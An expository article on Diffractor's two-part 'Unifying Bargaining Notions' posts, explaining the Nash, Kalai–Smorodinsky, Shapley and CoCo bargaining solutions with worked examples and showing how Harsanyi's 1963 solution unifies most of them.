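# Diffractor's "Unifying Bargaining Notions": Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, Shapley and CoCo values

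## The question the posts ask, and the answers of Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies agents who would all gain from an agreement but want different ones, such as a buyer and a seller or two states settling a border. The central question is how they should divide the gain. "Unifying Bargaining Notions", a two-part post from July 2022, addresses that question. Diffractor, who wrote it, is the pen name of a writer on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decisions, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for AI alignment research.

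Part one introduces four ideas from the economics literature: John Nash's bargaining solution, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rival to it, and two rules for players who can pay each other, the Shapley value and the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value. Part two argues that all of these except Kalai and Smorodinsky's are special cases of one general solution. Diffractor found it while trying to extend the CoCo value to games without payments, and was surprised when Nash's solution emerged. John Harsanyi had already found the general solution in 1963. Diffractor wrote up the connection because, as far as Diffractor could tell, it was not common knowledge on LessWrong. The sequence, *Unifying Bargaining*, is described in one line as containing a proof that the notions are "all equivalent". This is loose wording, since the notions apply to different kinds of game. They are related through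 a generalisation that covers them all.

Diffractor files the posts under decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Diffractor's other sequences include *UDT1.01* and *Infra-Bayesianism*. The first is about a variant of updateless decision theory, in which an agent still gives weight to situations that its observations have ruled out. The second is about learning when none of the agent's hypotheses fully describes the world. This kind of work is called agent foundations. However, the first bargaining post makes no argument about AI systems, and the players in its examples are couples, hot-dog sellers and aliens.

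### A dinner, and why aliens are the better example

Alice and Bob want to eat out together. If they can't agree on a restaurant, they stay at home and eat cold canned soup, which both of them like least. Each assigns a utility of 0 to the soup and 1 to their favourite restaurant. The utility of any other restaurant is the probability p at which they would be indifferent between eating there and a gamble that gives them their favourite with probability p and the soup otherwise. For example, if Alice's favourite is sushi and she is indifferent between Italian and a gamble with a 55% chance of sushi and a 45% chance of soup, then Italian is worth 0.55 to her.

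Diffractor plots the options as points on a plane. The scores below are illustrative and were chosen to give the same answer as those in the post.

| Option | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Italian | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Steakhouse | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Sandwiches | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Soup at home | 0 | 0 |

The soup is the disagreement point, the pair of utilities the players get if they reach no agreement. The couple can also choose a restaurant by lottery, which is worth to each of them the average of the restaurants' scores, weighted by the probabilities. The feasible set is all the pairs of utilities they can reach, including by lottery. On the plane, it is the convex hull of the points, the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them.

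Lotteries let Alice and Bob rule out Chinese, even though no single restaurant in the table is better for both of them. A fair coin flip between sushi and Italian is worth 0.775 to Alice and 0.625 to Bob, which is more than each would get from Chinese. They can rule out sandwiches without a lottery, because both prefer Italian.

The scores don't measure how much anyone cares. Someone with only a mild interest in food still gives a favourite restaurant 1 and the soup 0, so mild preferences count as much as strong ones. Diffractor gives three replies. First, dinner may be one part of a larger bargain. Perhaps Bob gets his way about food because Alice, who cares more about the furniture, gets her way there, and the solution for a whole relationship need not be the sum of the solutions to its separate disputes. Second, Alice may care about Bob's pleasure, in which case her utility function should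 already include it and her scores should mostly match his. Third, a perfectly selfish person who doesn't mind a partner's sulking will push as hard over a weak preference as over a strong one, so the strength of the preference makes little difference to the outcome.

For Diffractor, the true bargaining problem is how to split a pile of resources with nonsentient aliens who are willing to fight over it. The word "fair" carries human ideas about need and about who cares more, which the aliens needn't share. So Diffractor made up the word "chaa" for a mathematically distinguished outcome in a game where both sides want to avoid destructive conflict, one neutral enough that aliens would probably come up with it too. Finding the chaa outcome means comparing each side's best alternative to an agreement with the agreements on offer. It doesn't involve comparing how strongly the two sides feel,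 which is a question about fairness.

### What any solution should satisfy

Diffractor puts three requirements on a chaa outcome and calls them as obvious as can be.

The outcome a bargaining rule selects must lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes at which no player can gain without another losing. If a rule selected an outcome off the frontier, the players could treat it as a new disagreement point, bargain again and both do better, so this improved procedure would be the better rule.

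It must also have scale-and-shift invariance, meaning that the solution stays the same when a player's utilities are multiplied by a positive number or have a constant added to them. The functions U, 100U and 5U + 7 describe the same preferences, so Bob can't move the dinner towards the steakhouse by multiplying his scores by 100. This invariance lets us always set the disagreement point to (0, 0) and each player's best attainable utility to 1.

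The remaining requirement, symmetry, is that two players in interchangeable positions should get equal utilities. If only one of them can win, they should toss a coin. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by betraying the other but mutual betrayal hurts both, symmetry and Pareto optimality together point to mutual cooperation. In chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, they point to a coin toss over who swerves. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a follow-up mainly about threats, Diffractor counts symmetry among the essential properties of a bargaining solution and notes that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both have it.

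### A product and a diagonal

Write d₁ and d₂ for the two players' utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the feasible point, no worse than disagreement for either player, at which the product of the gains is largest:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

On the plane, this product is the area of the rectangle with the disagreement point and the chosen point at opposite corners. The scale of each player's utilities doesn't affect which point is chosen. If Bob multiplies his utilities by 100, every rectangle's area becomes 100 times as large, so the same point still gives the largest rectangle.

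Kalai and Smorodinsky look at how far each player could possibly get. Let m₁ be the most that player 1 can reach without pushing player 2 below the disagreement point, and m₂ the same for player 2. Their solution is the point on the Pareto frontier at which both players get the same share of their maximum possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

If the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each player's maximum utility is 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point where the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the frontier.

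For Alice and Bob, both solutions give the same lottery, a two-thirds chance of Italian and a one-third chance of sushi, worth 0.70 to each of them in the table's numbers. This agreement is a coincidence, and the solutions differ in a game with disagreement point (0, 0) and frontier y = 1 − x², where x and y are the utilities of players 1 and 2, each running from 0 to 1. Nash's product is x(1 − x²) = x − x³, whose slope, 1 − 3x², is zero at x = 1/√3, so the Nash solution is (0.577, 0.667). For Kalai and Smorodinsky, both maxima are 1, so x must equal y, and solving x = 1 − x² gives (0.618, 0.618). Compared with the Nash solution, this is better for player 1 and worse for player 2.

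Both points satisfy all three requirements. To single one out takes a further axiom, and the two camps add different ones.

### Nash's axiom and the lost bargaining chips

Nash's extra axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the players settle on an outcome, removing options they didn't choose should not change that outcome.

The curve shows how this axiom leads to Nash's solution. The straight line that touches the curve at the Nash point meets the axes at (1.155, 0) and (0, 1.333), and the whole feasible set lies beneath it. If the players could reach everything under this line, the feasible set would be a triangle. A change of scale makes the triangle symmetric, so the three shared requirements alone fix the answer at the midpoint of its sloping side, (0.577, 0.667), which is the Nash point. Removing the outcomes between the curve and the line leaves this point available,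 so by the axiom it is still the answer. The same construction works for any two-player bargaining game, which is why Nash's solution is the only one that meets all four conditions.

Diffractor finds the axiom "extremely baffling". Suppose we delete every option on the curve with x above 0.577. Player 1 loses every outcome better for them than the Nash point, while player 2 can still get up to 1. Nash's solution doesn't move. Yet in real haggling those options were worth something to player 1, who could have offered to give them up if player 2 gave up some extreme demands. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, player 1 does worse after the deletion. Player 1's maximum falls from 1 to 0.577, so the diagonal gets steeper and crosses the curve at (0.457, 0.791), where each player gets 79% of their maximum.

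One reader of the post defended the axiom, arguing that it makes bargaining more robust to variation in how somebody defines the game. Alice and Bob's dinner illustrates this. If the steakhouse closes, Nash's lottery stays the same, since they were never going to eat there. But Bob's best attainable score drops from 1 to 0.85, so under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution the chance of Italian falls from 67% to 54% and Bob's expected utility from 0.70 to 0.64. Worse, Bob can gain under their solution by adding a restaurant that Alice can barely stand and that he doesn't expect to visit. The same reader granted that the axiom is counterintuitive within a given game, and suggested dropping it if some unbiased process, itself a kind of bargaining, first settles what the game is.

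Another reader argued that nobody can call an axiom baffling before saying what the solution is for. The designer of a file-sharing protocol wants files to arrive quickly and doesn't care about bargaining chips, so the best arrangement is still the best when an inferior one becomes unavailable. That is true of a designer who ranks the outcomes from outside, but it is less relevant to the aliens, who have no designer to rank outcomes for them and will certainly care about their bargaining chips. The point about padding the menu does apply to the aliens, and it is the better defence of the axiom.

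### Kalai and Smorodinsky's axiom and what "more utility" means

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set changes so that player 1's maximum utility stays the same and, for every utility player 1 might get, the most player 2 can get alongside it is at least as high as before. Monotonicity requires that player 2 then receive no less than before. The same holds with the players swapped.

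Nash's solution fails this test. When the feasible set is the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 0), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both (3/4, 3/4). If the set is enlarged to the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0), the frontier becomes the line y = 1 − 0.3x, which is above the old frontier everywhere except at x = 0, where they meet. When player 1 gets 0.9, for example, the most player 2 can get rises from 0.30 to 0.73. But Nash's product x(1 − 0.3x) increases up to x = 1, so the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), and player 2's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.70 even though player 2's options have improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves along the diagonal to about (0.769, 0.769), a small gain for both players.

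A short argument shows that monotonicity leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With both players' maxima scaled to 1, let (k, k) be the point where the diagonal meets the frontier. The kite with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (k, k) and (1, 0) lies inside the feasible set and is symmetric, so its solution is (k, k). Expanding the kite to the full feasible set raises neither player's maximum and lowers neither player's prospects, so by monotonicity neither may get less than k. Since (k, k) is on the frontier, neither can get more than k unless the other gets less, so the solution must still be (k, k).

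Diffractor finds the axiom intuitive but has a reservation. Utility scales are arbitrary, so moving the frontier up is more like compressing the top of a player's utility function, which brings middling outcomes closer to the favourite, than like giving the player more of something real. On this view the player's tastes have changed, and it is less clear why the player should be rewarded for that.

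How much this reservation matters depends on why the frontier moved. If Bob grows fonder of Italian food, there is no neutral scale on which to compare him before and after, but there is one if a new restaurant opens. In the enlarged set above, player 2's worst and best outcomes are the same as before, so the scale between them hasn't changed. A drop from 0.75 to 0.70 therefore means that player 2 used to get an agreement as good as a 75% chance of the favourite, and now gets one only as good as a 70% chance. Player 2 would prefer the old agreement, which is still available, so in this case the complaint against Nash's solution is justified.

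### No single winner

Negotiators may find an axiom more convincing when they gain from it. Nalebuff (2019) observes that the two sets of axioms lead to different results and that parties can pick whichever favours their position. On the curve y = 1 − x², player 1 would argue for monotonicity and player 2 for independence.

Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, compares bargaining solutions by how easily a society can sustain them as norms, rather than by their axioms. In Tatur's model, people can impose outcomes that break the social norm, at a cost to themselves. Depending on what the model assumes about technology, the easiest norm to sustain may be Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, or an equal split of the money.

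Neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's is rational in the sense of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk. Peitler (2023) asks whether a bargaining solution can be read as the most preferred option of a chooser who obeys those axioms. The coin toss shows why these two cannot. When the only options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and lotteries between them, both solutions select only the fair lottery. A chooser who obeys the axioms may be indifferent between the lottery and the two options, but cannot strictly prefer the lottery to both. Peitler instead characterises the relative utilitarian solution, which puts both players' utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and maximises the sum. On the curve, this gives (0.5, 0.75), which differs from both of the other solutions.

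Diffractor leaves the question open at this stage. The three shared requirements are sound, but other, more obscure solutions also meet them, and there seems to be no one true chaa point for bargaining games. These solutions also apply only to bargaining games, which require everyone's consent to an agreement and a known payoff for each player if talks fail. Two hot-dog sellers deciding where to put their stands meet neither condition, because each can set up anywhere without asking the other, and what either earns without a deal depends on where the other goes.

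## When players can pay each other: the CoCo value and the Shapley value

The two sellers can settle their problem if one can pay the other. Game theorists call utility transferable when every player's utility is linear in some resource, such as money, and the players have enough of it to pay each other. Linear means that an extra dollar is worth the same to a player no matter how many dollars they already have.

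Money puts the players' utilities on a common scale. Bob can still add a constant to his utilities, but he can't multiply them by 100 unless everyone else does the same, which amounts to counting in cents instead of dollars.

When players can pay each other, Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's also coincide. Suppose a street vendor won't sell a burrito for less than $2 and a tourist won't pay more than $14. A sale creates a surplus of $12, which the price divides between them. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, which is largest when each gains $6. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives both players the same share of the most they could gain, which is $12 for each, so they again get $6 each and the burrito sells for $8.

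Readers of Diffractor's post objected that people don't value money this way, since a thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one. This hardly matters for a burrito, because utility is close to linear over sums that are small compared with a player's wealth, but it matters more when the stakes are large. In an earlier LessWrong discussion of the CoCo value, one commenter pointed out that linearity fails in the most important bargains, such as superintelligent AIs dividing up the universe. In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) acknowledge that their solution needs binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players, who value $50 for certain as much as a coin toss for $100.

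The assumption holds exactly, at any stakes, in one setting, which Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) suggest in *Cooperative strategic games*. Every player wants a single prize, and each player's payoff is the probability of winning it. Expected utility is linear in probability, so the players can trade chances of winning as if they were money.

### Splitting a game in two

In the burrito sale, nobody gains anything without a deal, so the disagreement point is fixed. There is no fixed disagreement point for Bob and Alice, the hot-dog sellers, who each choose between the beach and the airport. The beach has twice as many customers, Alice earns twice as much as Bob from the same crowd, and if they choose the same place, they each lose half their business.

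The CoCo value starts from a piece of arithmetic. If an outcome pays Bob b and Alice a, then

b = (b + a)/2 + (b − a)/2

a = (b + a)/2 + (a − b)/2

The half-sum is the same for both players, so a game with only the half-sums as payoffs is purely cooperative. The half-differences are the same size but have opposite signs, so a game with only those as payoffs is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains whatever the other loses.

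| Bob | Alice | Payoffs (Bob/Alice) | Half-sum | Half-difference (Bob/Alice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Beach | 50/100 | 75 | −25/25 |
| Beach | Airport | 100/100 | 100 | 0/0 |
| Airport | Beach | 50/200 | 125 | −75/75 |
| Airport | Airport | 25/50 | 37.5 | −12.5/12.5 |

Both parts have an obvious solution. In the cooperative game, the players pick the largest half-sum, 125, with Bob at the airport and Alice at the beach. In the contest, each player takes their maximin value, the most they can guarantee whatever the other does. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if both players may randomise, the most Alice can guarantee herself equals the least Bob can hold her to, so every contest of this kind has a single value.

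Neither player needs to randomise here, because the beach is better for each of them whatever the other does. If Alice goes to the beach, Bob scores −25 there and −75 at the airport. If she goes to the airport, he scores 0 at the beach and −12.5 at the airport. If Bob goes to the beach, Alice scores 25 there and 0 at the airport. If he goes to the airport, she scores 75 at the beach and 12.5 at the airport. So the contest ends at beach–beach, with −25 for Bob and 25 for Alice. Two players would choose this if each cared only about coming out ahead of the other. When one reader asked why the contest ends there, another replied that beach–beach maximises the surplus. That is wrong, since it brings in 150 and the best arrangement brings in 250.

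Adding the two parts gives Bob 125 − 25 = 100 and Alice 125 + 25 = 150. The sellers reach these payoffs without acting out the contest. Bob goes to the airport and earns 50, while Alice goes to the beach, earns 200, and pays him 50.

Neither Bob nor Alice could have secured more than their CoCo value alone. Bob can guarantee himself at most 50 and Alice at most 100, each by going to the beach. The same is true in every two-player game. If your opponent plays their best contest strategy, your half-difference can't exceed its contest value. The half-sum can't exceed the cooperative maximum, so your payoff, which is the sum of the two, can't exceed your CoCo value.

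### Why the older solutions agree

Another reader wondered why Alice and Bob don't split the total evenly and get 125 each. They evenly split only the gain over beach–beach, which pays them 50 and 100. Cooperation adds 100, so each of them gets 50 more.

This is how Nash himself approached such games in 1953. In his model, each player first declares a threat strategy, what they will do if bargaining fails. The two threats together fix a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), and the players then share the gain over it. With transferable utility and a best joint total of s, player 1 ends up with

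d₁ + (s − d₁ − d₂)/2 = s/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2

Because the total s doesn't depend on the threats, player 1 wants threats that make d₁ − d₂ as large as possible, and player 2 wants threats that make it as small as possible. This is the same contest over half-differences as before. Kohlberg and Neyman credit this short formula to Lloyd Shapley's 1984 lecture notes and report that Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, the Kalai of Kalai–Smorodinsky, found it independently.

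Others besides Nash reached this solution. Howard Raiffa proposed an arbiter who starts from hypothetical threats and improves on them, and Reinhard Selten derived a value from axioms. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that all the major solutions of this type coincide for two players with transferable utility and no private information. When the players can pay each other, the Pareto frontier is a straight line along which one player gains exactly the dollars the other loses. Improving on a pair of threats then means raising both payoffs by the same amount, so rules that give different answers on curved frontiers give the same answer here.

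Kalai and Kalai's 2011 paper uses an example of two hot-dog sellers to show how much side payments are worth. One seller makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. If side payments are impossible and both sellers threaten to go to the beach, Nash's solution is to toss a coin for it, which gives them an average of $420 and $140 respectively. With side payments, the more profitable seller always takes the beach, and they end up with $440 and $240.

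### The axioms behind the CoCo value

*Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) proves that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. The paper is an early draft of the 2013 article.

- **Pareto efficiency.** The two values must add up to the best joint total, so no money goes to waste.
- **Shift invariance.** A player who receives $100 before the game ends up exactly $100 richer, so the other player can't claim part of the gift.
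- **Payoff dominance.** If one player earns more than the other in every outcome, the rule can't give that player the smaller value.
- **Invariance to redundant strategies.** Nobody can gain by listing as a new option something they could already do by randomising.
- **Monotonicity in actions.** An extra option can't lower its owner's value. Nash equilibrium, the standard solution for players who can't make agreements, violates this. The axiom is also open to dispute, because the extra option may be a threat.
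- **Monotonicity in information.** Knowing more can't lower a player's value.

The information axiom matters only when players have private information. The draft illustrates this with two more hot-dog sellers. One has a perfect weather forecast but makes only 20 cents a hot dog, while the other makes $2. Without an agreement, they expect to make $98.30 together. If they share the forecast and coordinate, they expect $182. The CoCo value gives the forecaster $55 of that, compared with the $10.30 the forecaster would have expected alone.

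The uniqueness proof is short when there is no private information. Take any rule that obeys the axioms, and shift the payoffs so that the CoCo value is (0, 0). The best joint total is then 0, and player 1 has a strategy, possibly randomised, that on average pays them at least as much as player 2, whatever player 2 does. List that strategy as a separate option, which doesn't change either player's value, and delete player 1's other options, which can't raise player 1's value. Player 1 now always does at least as well as player 2 on average, so by payoff dominance player 1's value is at least as high as player 2's. If the two values still add up to 0 after the deletion, player 1 must get at least 0. The same argument with the roles reversed gives player 2 at least 0, so both get exactly 0.

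This argument can fail because the deleted options may include the ones that produced the best total. Kalai and Kalai fix this by first adding an option to the game. If both players consent, their payoffs rise by equal amounts until they sum to the best total. Taking away one player's power to consent restores the original game, so by monotonicity in actions the new option can't have hurt that player. The same is true of the other player, and since the best total hasn't changed, neither can have gained. With the option added, the deletions no longer change the best total.

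Diffractor knows of no comparably good rule for two players who can pay each other, and concludes that any sensible account of chaa for all games, with or without money, should give the CoCo value in this case.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value answers a different question, which is how a group should divide money it earned together when its members contributed unequally. The only input is a function v that gives, for each coalition S, the amount v(S) that the members of S could produce by themselves.

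Shapley proved in 1953 that four axioms determine the division: the players share out everything they produce; interchangeable players get equal shares; a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing; and if the group carries out two unrelated projects, each player's share of the combined proceeds is the sum of their shares from the two. Diffractor lists a fifth condition, that doubling the proceeds doubles every share, but the first four are enough to prove the theorem.

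One reader disliked the rule that non-contributors get nothing, and gave the example of people whose labour advanced AI has made worthless. Another replied that someone with nothing to offer or withhold has nothing to bargain with, and that the other players' utility functions already include any concern they have for such people. That reply fits the purpose of chaa, because chaa was not meant as a theory of justice.

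The division that satisfies the axioms pays each player their marginal contribution, averaged over all the orders in which the group could form. For player i in a group N of n players,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Suppose a factory has one owner and two workers. Each worker adds 1 to the output if the owner takes part, and nobody produces anything without the owner. The three can arrive in six different orders.

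| Order | Owner adds | Worker 1 adds | Worker 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, worker 1, worker 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Owner, worker 2, worker 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worker 1, owner, worker 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Worker 2, owner, worker 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worker 1, worker 2, owner | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 2, worker 1, owner | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

With ten workers, the owner would get 5 and each worker still 0.5.

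### From two players to many

The function v works for the factory because outsiders don't affect what a coalition can produce, but they do affect what a coalition of hot-dog sellers can earn. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this by setting v(S) to the coalition's maximin value, the total it can guarantee against everyone else. Shapley himself saw a difficulty with this measure, because it leaves out how much a threat hurts the people who make it.

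Kohlberg and Neyman show the effect with two firms that sell the same product at different costs and want to collude. Either firm can flood the market and leave its rival with nothing, so both have a maximin value of 0, and the Shapley value splits the profit equally. But flooding the market costs the high-cost firm more. Suppose the low-cost firm would make 16 as a monopolist and the high-cost firm 9. If each firm tries to maximise the difference between its own profit and its rival's, the low-cost firm ends up 16 − 9 = 7 ahead. The best joint profit is 16, so the CoCo value gives the low-cost firm (16 + 7)/2 = 11.5 and the high-cost firm (16 − 7)/2 = 4.5, instead of 8 each.

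Harsanyi had proposed this change for any number of players in 1963. Each coalition S plays a contest against everyone outside it, with each side acting as one player, and the contest value δ(S) is the largest lead in total payoff that S can guarantee. For the coalition of all the players, δ is the best joint total. Kohlberg and Neyman give a simple formula for the result, which they call "the value" and which is the CoCo value for n players. For each size k from 1 to n, average δ(S) over all the coalitions of k players that include player i, and call the result δᵢ,ₖ. Then

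valueᵢ = (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ) / n

For Bob the seller, δ is −50 alone and 250 together with Alice, and the average is 100, as before.

To apply the formula to the factory, suppose the owner receives the proceeds first and anyone can refuse to take part. The owner alone has a contest value of 0 against the two workers, because they stay at home, and the two workers together also have a value of 0 against the owner. The owner and one worker have a value of 1 against the other worker, because they carry on producing, so a worker alone has a value of −1. All three together make 2.

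- **Owner:** the averages for sizes 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1 and 2, so the value is 1.
- **Each worker:** the averages are −1, 0.5 and 2, so the value is 0.5.

These are the Shapley values, and the match is no accident. Suppose player i arrives after a group T and before a group U. In the reverse order, i arrives after U and before T. The two marginal contributions add up to

[v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] + [v(U ∪ {i}) − v(U)]

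and swapping the subtracted terms gives

[v(T ∪ {i}) − v(U)] + [v(U ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

Each bracket is now the worth of a coalition containing i minus the worth of the remaining players. So the Shapley value is an average of these differences, with the same weights as in Kohlberg and Neyman's formula. The n-player CoCo value replaces v(S) − v(N∖S) with δ(S), which also makes sense when the two sides can affect each other's payoffs. Diffractor reached the same expression by splitting an n-player game into one contest for every way of dividing the players into two sides, plus a game of pure cooperation.

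Kohlberg and Neyman show that five axioms determine this value. Four are Shapley's, restated for games in which players choose strategies. Under the fifth, balanced threats, every player's value is 0 if δ(S) is 0 for every coalition, including the whole group. In their earlier working paper, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), they made a stronger assumption, that all players get the same value whenever δ(S) is 0 for every coalition other than the whole group.

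Payoff dominance is missing from the list, and Kohlberg and Neyman call it unreasonable for more than two players. The working paper explains why with a four-player game in which only player 1 has a choice. Player 1 can give everyone 1, or can pay c to give the other three 0. When c is 1, player 1 never earns more than anyone else, yet the formula gives player 1 a value of 1.25 and the others about 0.92 each. Player 1 could not profit from a threat that costs as much as it destroys against a single opponent, but with three opponents, player 1 can side with some of them against the rest.

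### Who counts as a player?

One reader of the post imagined a factory owner who cites a high Shapley value to justify a high income. An employee replies that the builders of the factory, the scientists behind its machines and the parents who left the owner the money all contributed too. If they count as players, the owner's share shrinks.

Another reader calculated that dividing one player into several can change their joint share, though the reader had expected it to stay the same. Suppose the factory has two owners who must both consent. A worker now adds 1 only by arriving after both, which happens a third of the time, so each worker's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The owners' joint share rises from 1 to 4/3, although the factory produces the same amount as before. With nine owners, the workers would together get a tenth of the output.

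The n-player CoCo value behaves the same way. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a large number of developers whose projects all need approval from a regulator, who must approve all of them or none. The regulator's value is about 25% of the total output. If there are two regulators, they get about 42% between them when both must approve, but only a twelfth when either can approve alone.

This result makes sense for the regulators, since two officials who can each block a project are harder to buy off than one. It also makes sense for two owners who can each refuse independently. An owner who only claims to be two people has one veto, so counting a second would be a factual mistake. The same reasoning answers part of the employee's argument. The builders and the parents can't withdraw the contributions they have already made, so they have no move in today's negotiation, though they would have been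 players in a game that began before anyone built the factory.

The harder case is when an owner gives a friend a genuine veto before talks begin. The friend is then a real player, so the owners' side gets more. A worker can restore the even split by making their own labour conditional on a partner's consent, but none of the axioms discourages either side from adding more such players.

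## One solution behind three: importance weights, CoCo equilibria and Harsanyi

The CoCo value works only for players who can pay each other. To extend it to games without money, Diffractor introduces an imaginary currency, computes the CoCo value in it, and looks for an outcome where nobody would need to pay anyone.

### Prices on the Pareto frontier

The currency comes from the shape of the Pareto frontier. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, so any point on the frontier has a straight line through it (a plane, with three players) that keeps the whole feasible set on one side. If the line is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ = c, the chosen point maximizes a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ over the feasible set. The multipliers a₁ and a₂ are the players' importance weights at that point. They give the direction perpendicular to the frontier, and only their ratio matters.

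Any efficient outcome therefore looks like the choice of a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of the players' utilities. On the curve y = 1 − x², the weights at the point (x, 1 − x²) are (2x, 1), so at the Nash point, (0.577, 0.667), they are (1.155, 1).

These weights also work as prices. Near the Nash point, raising player 1's utility by 0.01 lowers player 2's by about 0.0115. If a unit of player 1's utility is priced at 1.155 "curnits", Diffractor's word for currency units, and a unit of player 2's at one curnit, small moves along the frontier leave the total in curnits unchanged, as if one player had paid the other. The prices hold only near the Nash point, because the frontier bends away from its tangent line there.

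At a corner of the feasible set, more than one set of weights works. For example, in the kite-shaped set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (3/4, 3/4) and (1, 0), player 1's weight at (3/4, 3/4) can be anything from a third of player 2's to three times as much.

### Ending where you started

To test a point on the frontier, Diffractor would have the players do the following:

1. Read off the importance weights at that point.
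2. Multiply each player's utilities by their weight, which converts them to curnits.
3. Compute the CoCo value as if curnits were real money.
4. Divide by the weights to convert back.

If the result is the point they started from, it is a CoCo equilibrium.

In a bargaining game with disagreement point (0, 0), either player can hold the contest to a tie by refusing every offer, so the CoCo value splits the curnits equally. On the curve, three starting points give these results:

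| Starting point | Weights | Total curnits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (0.577, 0.667) | (1.155, 1) | 1.333 | (0.577, 0.667) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (0.618, 0.618) | (1.236, 1) | 1.382 | (0.559, 0.691) |
| Lopsided (0.1, 0.99) | (0.2, 1) | 1.01 | (2.525, 0.505) |

Only the Nash point leads back to itself. The Kalai–Smorodinsky point leads to an outcome just outside the feasible set, since player 2 can get at most 0.6875 when player 1 gets 0.559. At the lopsided point's weights, player 1's half of the curnits would buy a utility of 2.525, but player 1 can get at most 1. Players who do badly at a point have low weights there, so a few curnits buy them a lot of utility.

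The result for Nash holds in every two-player bargaining game. At the point where the product of the gains is largest, the weights are proportional to (u₂ − d₂, u₁ − d₁), so

a₁(u₁ − d₁) = a₂(u₂ − d₂)

This means that both players gain the same number of curnits over the disagreement point, as the CoCo value requires. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a CoCo equilibrium only when it coincides with the Nash solution, so Diffractor's unification leaves it out.

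If the players have real money, the frontier is flat and every weight is 1, so the procedure gives the ordinary CoCo value from any starting point. The procedure is also scale-and-shift invariant. If player 1 multiplies all their utilities by 100, their weight falls by a factor of 100 and their payoffs in curnits stay the same.

Bob and Alice, the hot-dog sellers, illustrate the case with no fixed disagreement point and no side payments. Their frontier joins the two ways of dividing the beach and the airport, which pay Bob and Alice (100, 100) and (50, 200). Along it, Bob loses 1 for every 2 that Alice gains, so the weights are 2 for Bob and 1 for Alice, and either arrangement is worth 300 curnits in total. If talks fail, both sellers still go to the beach, where each now makes 100 curnits, so the contest is a tie and each is due 150 curnits. That is 75 for Bob and 150 for Alice, which is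 what they expect if they toss a coin for the beach. With side payments, Bob got 100 and Alice 150.

### Harsanyi's route

In *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), Harsanyi reached the same solution by extending Nash's. The summary in his collected *Papers in Game Theory* already describes this solution as a generalisation of both the Shapley value and the Nash solution.

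As in Nash's 1953 model, each coalition S chooses its threat strategy against the players outside it, N∖S, with the final bargain in mind. Harsanyi showed that all members of a coalition would choose the same threat, even if each cared only about their own final payoff. This is easy to see when the players have money, because a bigger lead for the coalition over N∖S raises every member's value by the same amount.

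Diffractor's full definition, the coalition-perfect CoCo equilibrium, also specifies a strategy for every coalition. Let Uᵢ be player i's utility function and uᵢ(S) what player i would get if S and N∖S carried out their threats against each other. Let Z(S) be the sum of aᵢuᵢ(S) over the members of S, the coalition's total in curnits. The definition has four conditions:

1. The payoffs when everyone cooperates, uᵢ(N), lie on the Pareto frontier.
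2. One set of weights a₁, …, aₙ applies to the whole group and to every coalition.
3. Given what N∖S does, the strategy of S maximises its lead in curnits, Σ aᵢUᵢ over members minus Σ aⱼUⱼ over outsiders.
4. Each coalition divides its curnits by the Shapley formula:

aᵢuᵢ(S) = Σ [ (|R| − 1)! (|S| − |R|)! / |S|! ] × [ Z(R) − Z(S∖R) ]

where the sum runs over every R within S that contains i.

Harsanyi's conditions, as Diffractor restates them, differ only in the fourth. Each coalition splits its gains by the Nash solution instead, measured from a fallback payoff tᵢ(S) for each member:

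aᵢ[uᵢ(S) − tᵢ(S)] = aⱼ[uⱼ(S) − tⱼ(S)] for all i and j in S

tᵢ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |R| + 1) uᵢ(R)

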